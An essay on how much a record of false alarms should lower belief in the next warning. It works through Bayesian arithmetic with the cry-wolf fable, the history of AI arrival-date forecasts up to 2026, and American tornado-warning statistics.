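# How much a history of false alarms should lower credence in the next warning

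## What one failed warning tells you

A false alarm is a warning of an event that did not happen in the time and place stated. People who have lived through several may believe the next warning less, or stop responding to warnings, which disaster researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Forecasters have been predicting dates for human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and sceptics likewise cite the many dates that have passed as a reason to disbelieve the latest one.

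In the Library of Congress' *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a bored shepherd boy twice shouts "Wolf!" to amuse himself and laughs at the villagers who run to help. When a wolf does come, he shouts again, but nobody comes, and the wolf kills a great many of the sheep. How much should the two false cries have lowered the villagers' belief in the third?

The fable of the boy who cried wolf is about a liar, so it is an awkward guide to most false alarms, which come from people who meant what they said. The villagers found the boy laughing, so they knew he had shouted as a prank. When a forecast storm turns out to sea, the public knows much less about how the forecaster decided to warn them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) retell the story without the prank and wonder whether tradition has been too harsh on the boy. An honest boy who shouted whenever he thought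 a wolf likely enough would still have called the villagers out for nothing on many days. Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts produce "false" alarms. If a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance of a storm on each of a hundred days, about seventy of those days will be calm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no warning system has four possible outcomes, which forecasters set out in a two-by-two table. The counts below come from Sergeant John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, a classic case that Stephenson (2000) reworks in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

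| | Tornado happened | No tornado happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | Miss: 23 | Correct rejection: 2,680 |

A hit is a warning whose event happened, and a miss is an event that happened without a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of issued warnings that were false alarms, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of occasions without an event on which the forecaster still issued a warning. Finley's rate was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Even specialists use the terms differently. Roulston and Smith, for example, write "false alarm rate" where they mean the ratio.

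Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, but the forecasts were still informative because tornadoes are rare. They occurred in 51 of his 2,803 region-and-time slots, a base rate of 1.8%. The base rate is how often an event happens in comparable periods, before considering any warning. When Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred 28% of the time, about fifteen times the base rate. If he had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been correct.

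Finley preferred to count all his correct forecasts, including those of no tornado, and claimed 96.6% accuracy. A critic, Gilbert, replied the same year that forecasting "no tornado" every time would score 98.2%. That strategy would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss all 51 tornadoes.

The rarer an event, the higher the false alarm ratio of even a good detector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user, so about 77% of positives are false alarms. But a positive result still makes heroin use more than seven times as likely as it was before. A listener can therefore learn little from a false alarm ratio without also knowing the base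 rate.

### Belief, action and response

People who talk about "crying wolf" mix up three questions: what a listener should believe about the next warning, whether the listener should act on it, and what listeners actually do.

How much to believe a warning depends on the evidence, and arithmetic can settle a good deal of that. Whether to act on it also depends on the stakes. A warning that is probably false can still be worth obeying when responding is easy and the loss would be large. The villagers could reasonably have doubted the boy's third cry and gone to the pasture anyway, since even a liar would shout if he saw a real wolf.

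How listeners actually respond has to be observed, and the answer need not match either of the others. Roulston and Smith likewise distinguish models that prescribe how forecast users should respond from models that describe how they do. The descriptive question is unsettled. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect "still debatable". Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, reports that people usually keep responding to later warnings if they understand why the earlier one failed. She also cites research in which warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio became less effective over time at getting people to prepare. Even if people kept responding, that would not prove they still believed the warnings, and those who stopped might only have grown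 tired of the expense.

### How far belief should fall

Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Bayes' rule governs how credence should change with new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1, and a credence of 80% is odds of 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

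Here the claim is that the warner is informed, in the sense that events the warner puts at 90% happen about 90% of the time. The alternative is that the warner knows nothing, so that the chance of the event stays wherever the listener would have put it without the warning. Call the warner's probability *p* and the listener's own *q*. The evidence is that the event did not happen. An informed warner would see that outcome with probability 1 − *p*, an uninformed one with probability 1 − *q*. So, after one failure:

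**new odds that the warner is informed = old odds × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)**

Suppose a listener gives even odds that a warner is informed, and would put the event at 5% without the warning. If the warner said 90% and the event doesn't happen, those odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.95, about 0.105, and the listener's credence that the warner is informed falls from 50% to about 9.5%. If the warner said 20%, the multiplier is 0.80/0.95, about 0.84, and credence falls only to about 46%. Each further failure multiplies the odds again, provided it is a separate trial.

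The listener can then estimate the probability of the next event by averaging the warner's probability and the base rate, weighting the first by the credence that the warner is informed and the second by one minus that credence.

| | Before any failure | After one failure | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warner says 90%:** credence that the warner is informed | 50% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| **Warner says 90%:** credence that the next event will happen | 47.5% | 13% | 5% |
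| **Warner says 20%:** credence that the warner is informed | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| **Warner says 20%:** credence that the next event will happen | 12.5% | 12% | 11% |

How much a failed warning lowers credence in the warner depends on how confident the warning was. After three failed 90% warnings, the listener has almost no credence left in the warner and goes back to the 5% base rate. Three failed 20% warnings lower the original credence by only about a quarter, so the next warning carries nearly as much weight as the first. It takes thirteen failed 20% warnings in a row to lower credence as much as a single failed 90% warning.

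The result also depends on the listener's initial credence, which Bayes' rule does not supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, philosophers still disagree about what constrains a person's credences before the evidence comes in, beyond consistency. A listener who began 90% sure of the warner would be at 49% after one failed 90% warning and at 1% after three. Two listeners with different histories can therefore end with very different credences and both be reasoning correctly, though they should agree on the multiplier if they agree on *p* and *q*.

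A warning that comes true multiplies the odds that the warner is informed by *p*/*q*, which is 4 for a 20% warning against a 5% base rate. If someone gives five such warnings and one comes true, the false alarm ratio is 80%, but the odds that this person is informed have doubled, because the one success outweighs the four failures. A listener who counted only the failures would have lowered the odds.

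Leniency towards modest warnings also benefits warners who know nothing. Such a person, saying "20%" every time, still keeps 37% credence after three failures and falls below 10% only at the thirteenth. For events that happen once in a generation, nobody will live to see thirteen trials. The listener has to look at the warner's reasons, or at the same warner's forecasts of more common events, because the record of failures is too weak to separate knowledge from bluff.

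The formula also needs a *p*, and many warnings, such as "Wolf!", come without one. If a listener hears the warning as a certainty, *p* is 100%, the multiplier is zero, and one failure ends all trust in the warner. Some philosophers' formal models work this way. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines one by Bovens and Hartmann, in which a source is either infallible or answers at random, so a single false report proves it random. The paper treats this as a deliberate simplification, but it is a severe one for warnings because it leaves out the warner who knows something and overstates it.

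The answer changes if the warner might be overconfident. Suppose the listener starts with three equally likely possibilities: the warner's 90% is accurate, the warner is overconfident and the events happen 40% of the time, or the warner knows nothing. After three failures, 90% accuracy is almost ruled out, as before. But the listener still has about 20% credence that the warner is overconfident, so the next warned event gets a probability of about 12% instead of 5%. Much of what people dismiss as crying wolf may be overconfidence of this kind. The listener should stop taking the stated number at face value, but the warning can still be a reason to think the event is more likely.

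*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling of the fable, defends people who warn of a small chance of disaster. The boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf and twice finds none. The villagers dismiss him as an alarmist, and on the third day the wolf eats them all. Suppose the villagers began with even odds that his warnings were reliable, and would otherwise have put the chance of a wolf at 1%. By the formula, the two false alarms should have lowered their trust in him only from 50% to about 48%. The parable is right about the boy, but it doesn't excuse someone who announces certain disaster and later explains that it was only a possibility, because *p* should be the probability that listeners had good reason to hear at the time.

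Some experimental evidence suggests that false alarms reduce trust more when the warnings are unqualified. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), American students played a hundred rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens, worth ten cents. The price was 25 tokens for some players and 75 for others. Each round, some saw the exact probability of the loss, some saw only the advice "take the cost" or "take the risk", some saw both, and some saw neither. Plain advice was better at keeping players on their default choice when the default was right, while stated probabilities were better at getting them to leave it when they should. Bolton and Katok found the cry-wolf effect more strongly associated with plain advice, and they suggest this explains why the advice was worse at getting players to leave the default. Forecasts that gave both the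 probability and the advice captured most of the gains of each.

The players who got advice had been told that following it would earn them the most money possible on average, and that it would sometimes be wrong. Players who believed this had no reason to trust the advice less after a false alarm. Their trust fell anyway, so the result is evidence of how people react to false alarms rather than what they should believe. The effect may differ in size for evacuation orders, which a family might face twice in ten years, because the stakes in the experiment were small and players got feedback after every round.

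This arithmetic concerns a single warner. A reader who commented on the parable observed that warnings of global catastrophe are more like a village with many boys, each giving a different percentage. If no wolf appears after the first boy's warning, the formula lowers the listener's credence in that boy. Lowering credence in the second boy also requires assuming that whatever misled the first misled him too, perhaps because both heard the same rustling bush.

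## The record of AI dates, 1957 to 2026

An AI date is a forecast that human-level AI, or a named step towards it, will arrive by a given time. Many such dates have passed. How much each failure should count depends on what the forecaster claimed and how confidently, and popular lists of failed AI dates often get one or the other wrong.

The table lists ten of the best-known forecasts. The wording of those up to 1970 comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original sources in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The quotation behind the 1988 date comes from the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list. The last row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

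| Forecaster | Year | Method | Date and claim | Confidence stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Judgement | 1967: a computer is world chess champion | "Will" | Happened in 1997 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | "My own guess" | 1979, range 1972–1989: a really useful artificial brain | Better than even that it comes within 100 years | Not by 1989 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Judgement | 1980: machines can do any work a man can do | "Will be capable" | Not by 1980 |
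| I. J. Good | 1962 | Guess, building up from a lizard's intelligence | 1978: machines cause an explosive development in science | "For what it is worth" | Not by 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Judgement, from the programs of the day | Within a generation, so about 1997: creating AI is a problem "substantially solved" | "Convinced" | Not by 1997 |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | Judgement | 1994, give or take ten years: an ultraintelligent machine | A range | Not by 2004 |
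| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Growth in computing power | 2010: computers with humanlike abilities | "Confident" | Not by 2010 |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | Judgement of an AI company's head | End of 2025: AI smarter than any human | "Probably" | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Judgement of an AI company's head | Within three to six months: AI writes 90% of code | No probability | Missed; later probably true inside some AI companies |
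| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Trends, war games, expert feedback | 2027 as the single most likely year | Highly uncertain | Still open |

### The early forecasts in context

Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made his chess forecast in a 1957 talk. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect, so for them a forecast about chess was close to a forecast about human-level AI.

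In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI.

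The context doesn't soften the claim that much. In economics, a person's comparative advantage is the work in which they lag least behind the competition, and people would have one even if machines did every job better. Simon still predicted that machines would be technologically able to do any work by 1980, and they were not. The passage does show that he expected people to keep working alongside machines. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions omits this context and dates the sentence to 1965, which puts its deadline in 1985.

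Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was more careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that the job would take a generation. But critics often quote a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Brad Darrach reported that Minsky promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years".

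Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and, in an interview published in 1997, called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described Shakey, a robot at Stanford, as able to explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

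Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is less well supported. He remembered agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the *Life* quotation as a forecast that failed in 1978, though Minsky probably never made that forecast.

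Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, was the only one of the three to quantify his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he named 1978 and estimated a cost that works out at $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that before the century ended someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, 15 years later than the centre of the forecast he had made 11 years before.

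All of Good's dates have passed, but his hedges mean that the misses should lower trust in him less. Suppose a listener in 1965 gave even odds that Good was informed, read "more probable than not" as a 55% chance of the machine by 2000, and would otherwise have put that chance at 10%. When 2000 came without the machine, the listener's credence that Good was informed would have fallen from 50% to 33%. If the same listener had taken Simon's "will" as a certainty, they would have lost all trust in Simon when his deadline passed in 1967.

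### What the rest of the field expected

Some researchers were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false because it assumed they would stay as they were. Minsky offered a bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and wondered whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

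Another doubter was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a report for the RAND Corporation in 1965 attacking the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that the great majority of early AI publications gave no view on how soon human-level AI would come, and that researchers who doubted it would come soon may have had less reason to write about it. The surviving record may therefore overrepresent people who expected it soon.

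The earliest survey of experts supports this. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence said when they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that (the figures are rounded). So in the last years of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, about three-quarters of those surveyed did not expect human-level AI within two decades. The first two groups' dates had passed by 2022, while the 42% have not yet been proved wrong.

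After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next couple of decades. The earlier optimism had failed by then, and many researchers had learned from their own false alarms to avoid such talk. This was a cry-wolf effect on the forecasters rather than on their audience.

People often cite the boom of the early 1980s as the second great false alarm. It concerned expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them configured orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some of the publicity went beyond narrow programs. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but the rest of it focused on how hard even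 simple programs were to get working.

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that the excitement was mostly about selling narrow programs. The collection of published forecasts he examined includes only three forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive that were made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were warning against overselling, and at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the disappointment they hoped to avoid. Investors in expert systems had reason to feel misled, but the bust of that industry is weak evidence about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

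### How many separate alarms

The collection holds 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, which Muehlhauser sorted by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had gathered in the 1990s on mailing lists about transhumanism and the technological singularity, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%, which leaves 19 others (the study gives 29, but that doesn't fit its total of 65).

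The interviewees were a mixed group, among them the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they answered similar questions within about a year of each other, so their answers are more like one survey than 23 separate warnings. The people who built the collection also had ties to those in it through their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s circle, and the institute had created the website where most of the interviews appeared. Someone searching among machine learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

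In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions from the same collecting effort in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They found that experts contradicted each other widely, and that their dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier dates that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. A date that always stays about 20 years off suggests the forecaster's habits more than the state of the technology, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such a clustered collection, and his caution applies here too.

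It also no longer holds. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity that runs a podcast on AI, pointed out in January that even well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who once thought a machine able to replace a human worker was decades away, now think it is about ten years away.

The ten forecasts in the table come from seven sources. Good made three of them and Simon made two, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. The forecasts from before 1971 can fairly be described as one burst of confidence among a few founders of a new field, repeated in different words. Counting each quotation as an independent failure exaggerates the record.

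### What the scorecards leave out

Several websites now grade AI forecasts. They are useful for finding old statements but poor guides to reliability. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels every entry either "falsified" or "open", so it has no category for forecasts that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) counts 44 missed claims by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. Calculating a false alarm ratio requires counting successes as well as failures, and these lists exclude successes by design.

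AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-publicised forecasts by September 2026 and scored one as a hit, Yudkowsky's side of a bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The false alarm ratio is therefore 80%, a little worse than Finley's for tornadoes. But five forecasts chosen for their prominence are too few to be strong evidence, and there is no agreed base rate for AI milestones to compare them with.

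Grading also depends on how the grader interprets the forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The number of radiologists is a fair test of his advice about training but a weak test of his claim about performance, because a hospital can have software that reads scans better than radiologists do and still need radiologists. Andrew Ng, a former head of AI research at Baidu, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate most one-second mental tasks "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives this forecast a deadline of 2021, which Ng never set.

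The forecasts by Musk and Amodei are easier to grade because both named short periods. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but this had not happened by the end of 2025. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable reports that later public estimates at major companies were around 25–30%, and notes that the figure varies by company and counting method.

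### Why forecasts swung in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Early in 2025 the heads of the leading laboratories were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within about two to five years. By autumn many forecasters had pushed their dates back again. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected arrival of strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

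80,000 Hours attributes the retreat to what people learned about the new models during the year. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, mostly didn't improve the models at messier work such as booking a flight or organising an event, though many had hoped it would. More than two-thirds of the improvement seems to have come from giving the models more time to think, and there weren't enough chips to multiply that time again. Training by trial and error was also very inefficient. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that models might learn a millionth as much from each unit of computation as they had in earlier training, though later critics thought his data were limited.

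That explanation came out in January 2026 and needed an update within weeks. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models on the same day. Programmers reported that their work was changing fast, and forecast dates moved earlier. 80,000 Hours judged in its February update that opinion had probably overshot in both directions, and that the mood had changed more than the technology.

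Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, have published their estimates throughout, so readers can follow the swing in individual forecasts. The scenario's title misled many readers. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode when a forecaster allows for many ways in which things could take much longer.

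Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, mentioned at the launch that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he considered most likely and because changing it would have been annoying.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
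| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

These figures come mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), for which Lifland reviewed both men's old statements. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest figures are rough, since Lifland had to infer Kokotajlo's 2018 median from a 30% chance by 2040.

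The group published this history because newspapers had reported the later dates as a retreat. The *Guardian*, for instance, announced that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Several articles compared the old modal year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Still, between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. One cause was a new model of AI progress, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

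In the spring the dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to new models keeping to a fast trend in the length of software task that an AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from five and a half months to four. He now expected AI that could replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028 instead of late 2029.

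In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought the dates only slightly closer. They had added two other forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The probabilities they give for AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so their forecasts are again close to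 the year in the scenario's title. In January, 80,000 Hours had said it would be pretty shocking to see AI research fully automated in 2027.

Less than three months before the November post, even the group's most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by that month. By Bayes' rule, surprises in this direction also count against a model, and one this unlikely is strong evidence. Lifland and colleagues devote part of their post to what may have been wrong with the model. Their new forecast relies heavily on one report about one company. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report concerns the automation of AI research and gives no reason to think that AI will then match experts in every other field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the shorter dates but puts the chance of the automated researcher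 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

None of these revisions counts as a false alarm under the definition, because the forecasters changed each date before it had passed. A forecaster who keeps moving the date could avoid ever being wrong. Claims that can be checked early guard against this, and *AI 2027* contains many. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. The project also admitted errors, such as the prediction that the Chinese government would have brought its companies' AI projects together by mid-2026. The forecasters graded themselves, but this is a better test than the scorecards offer, because the predictions were specific and the forecasters published their failures along with their successes.

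Even if the forecasters' median dates pass, readers should lose only some trust in them, because a median is a 50% forecast. By the formula for a failed warning, one missed median at most halves the odds that the forecaster is reliable. A reader who took *AI 2027* as a promise for 2027 will lose far more trust than the forecasts justify if the year ends uneventfully.

### Forecasts that came true late

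Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. He had allowed ten years and it took forty. Keenable remarks of all such cases that a later arrival does not make the deadline right, and anyone who had planned for a computer champion in 1967 would have planned badly. But a sceptic who concluded in 1967 that a computer would never win would also have been wrong. Deep Blue could do hardly anything besides play chess, so its win did not mean what Simon's generation had thought it would.

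Amodei's forecast about code seems to have come true much sooner after its deadline, at least at AI companies. In January 2026, about ten months after he spoke, 80,000 Hours was already considering what it would mean if AI wrote 90–95% of the code at an AI company. One of its answers was that research might be no faster, because each improvement gets harder to find and the extra help may only make up for that. The share was surely lower across the whole economy, and Amodei did not make clear whether he meant AI companies or the whole economy.

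Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd suggests, as a rough rule, that what the heads of AI companies said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Most other forecasters expected too little progress.

The next prediction to come due is one of Anthropic's, that AGI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the acceleration of 2026, predicted that events would clearly falsify this by mid-2026. It is also hard to tell how confident Anthropic was in the date, because some of its statements, such as "we expect", imply a probability above 50% and others are weaker.

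## Tornado warnings

Few AI forecasts can be checked yet, and nobody grades them consistently. American tornado warnings are much better documented. The National Weather Service has scored them since 1986, and about three in four in recent decades have been false alarms. Researchers have also asked thousands of people how they respond to the warnings, and the results conflict.

### How forecasters issue and check a warning

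Forecasters at the Weather Service's 122 local offices issue a tornado warning when the evidence suggests that a tornado has formed or is about to. They use radar, the state of the atmosphere, reports from people on the ground and sometimes gut instinct, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The warning names an area and a period and advises people there to shelter at once, but gives no probability. Until October 2007, each warning covered whole counties. Since then, forecasters have drawn a smaller shape around the storm's likely track.

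The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if it finds no evidence that a tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period. Some official false alarms are therefore near misses, in which a tornado struck just outside the area. By this measure, 74% of warnings from January 2009 to January 2014 were false alarms. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) gives a more recent figure of 69%.

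The false alarm ratio is high because forecasters have to decide early. Radar can show a storm rotating, but often the rotation never reaches the ground. Waiting until somebody saw a tornado would give people in its path less time to shelter.

The official targets allow for many false alarms. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system for a government watchdog, lists three of them. The false alarm ratio should be at most 71%, warnings should cover at least 72% of the time that an average tornado spends on the ground, and people should get at least 13 minutes' notice on average. In the twelve years after 2011, the Weather Service met the false alarm target nine times and never met the other two.

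### Fewer false alarms, more misses

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses signal detection theory to show why reducing false alarms conflicts with reducing missed tornadoes. The theory treats each storm as giving the forecaster some amount of evidence, and the forecaster warns when that evidence passes a threshold. Storms that will produce a tornado tend to give more evidence than storms that won't, but the two groups overlap, so raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses. To reduce both at once, forecasters need science or equipment that better separates the two groups.

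Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms a forecaster considers will produce a tornado. For 2008 to 2011, they put the gap between storms with and without tornadoes at roughly 1 to 1.35 standard deviations. The table applies their model to 1,000 storms, 100 of them with tornadoes, using a gap of 1.2.

| Evidence the forecaster demands | Tornadoes warned | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
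|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76 | 24 | 278 | 79% |
| Moderate | 66 | 34 | 191 | 74% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 104 | 68% |
| Very high | 21 | 79 | 20 | 49% |

When the false alarm ratio is near 75%, lowering it by one percentage point reduces the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn of by about two percentage points. To bring the ratio just below half, they would have to miss about four in five tornadoes.

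The moderate and high rows are close to what happened in the United States before and after 2012. In 1986 forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes before they touched down, and by 2011 they warned of 70%. The gain probably came partly from a new radar network in the early 1990s and partly from a lower warning threshold later that decade. In May 2011 a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri. After that year's disasters, the Weather Service came under pressure to reduce false alarms because many people thought residents had stopped taking warnings seriously.

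In 2012 forecasters began issuing fewer warnings and cut the usual warning length from 45 minutes to 30. The false alarm ratio fell, but by 2016 forecasters were warning of only 50% of tornadoes in advance. When they did warn in advance, the average lead time was 15.6 minutes, down from 18.8 before 2012.

Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters were as skilled as before but had started to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not study individual decisions, but their case is good. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes was about the same in both periods. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, which are also the most common.

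The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, reports that it reduced false alarms without missing a larger share of tornadoes. *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* compares the office's record before and after that month. The office's false alarm ratio fell from 83.0% to 58.3%, while it warned of 70.6% of tornadoes in both periods. The forecasters credit better radar and their own research, which found, for example, that rotating storms in Alabama produced tornadoes more often when the cloud base was 700 to 800 metres up. This could be a real gain in skill, but the second period included only 94 tornadoes, and the office left out April 2011, its worst month. The national figures show no similar gain.

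Tornado emergencies, a rare top level of alert for tornadoes likely to cause catastrophic damage, are at the other extreme, with a false alarm ratio of 3%. All three false alarms came from a single Arkansas storm in April 2022, when strong winds and poor visibility probably led people to report tornado damage that wasn't there. Forecasters normally need confirmation of a tornado before they declare an emergency, so the ratio is almost bound to be low. But this requirement also means that emergencies covered only 23% of tornadoes rated 3 or higher on the 0-to-5 scale of tornado damage.

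### When a doubtful warning is worth obeying

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C*, whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss *L* if it does. Let *p* be the probability of the event, given the warning. Someone who acts pays *C* every time. Someone who doesn't act loses *L* with probability *p*, an average loss of *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, so the rule is:

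**act when *p* > *C* / *L***

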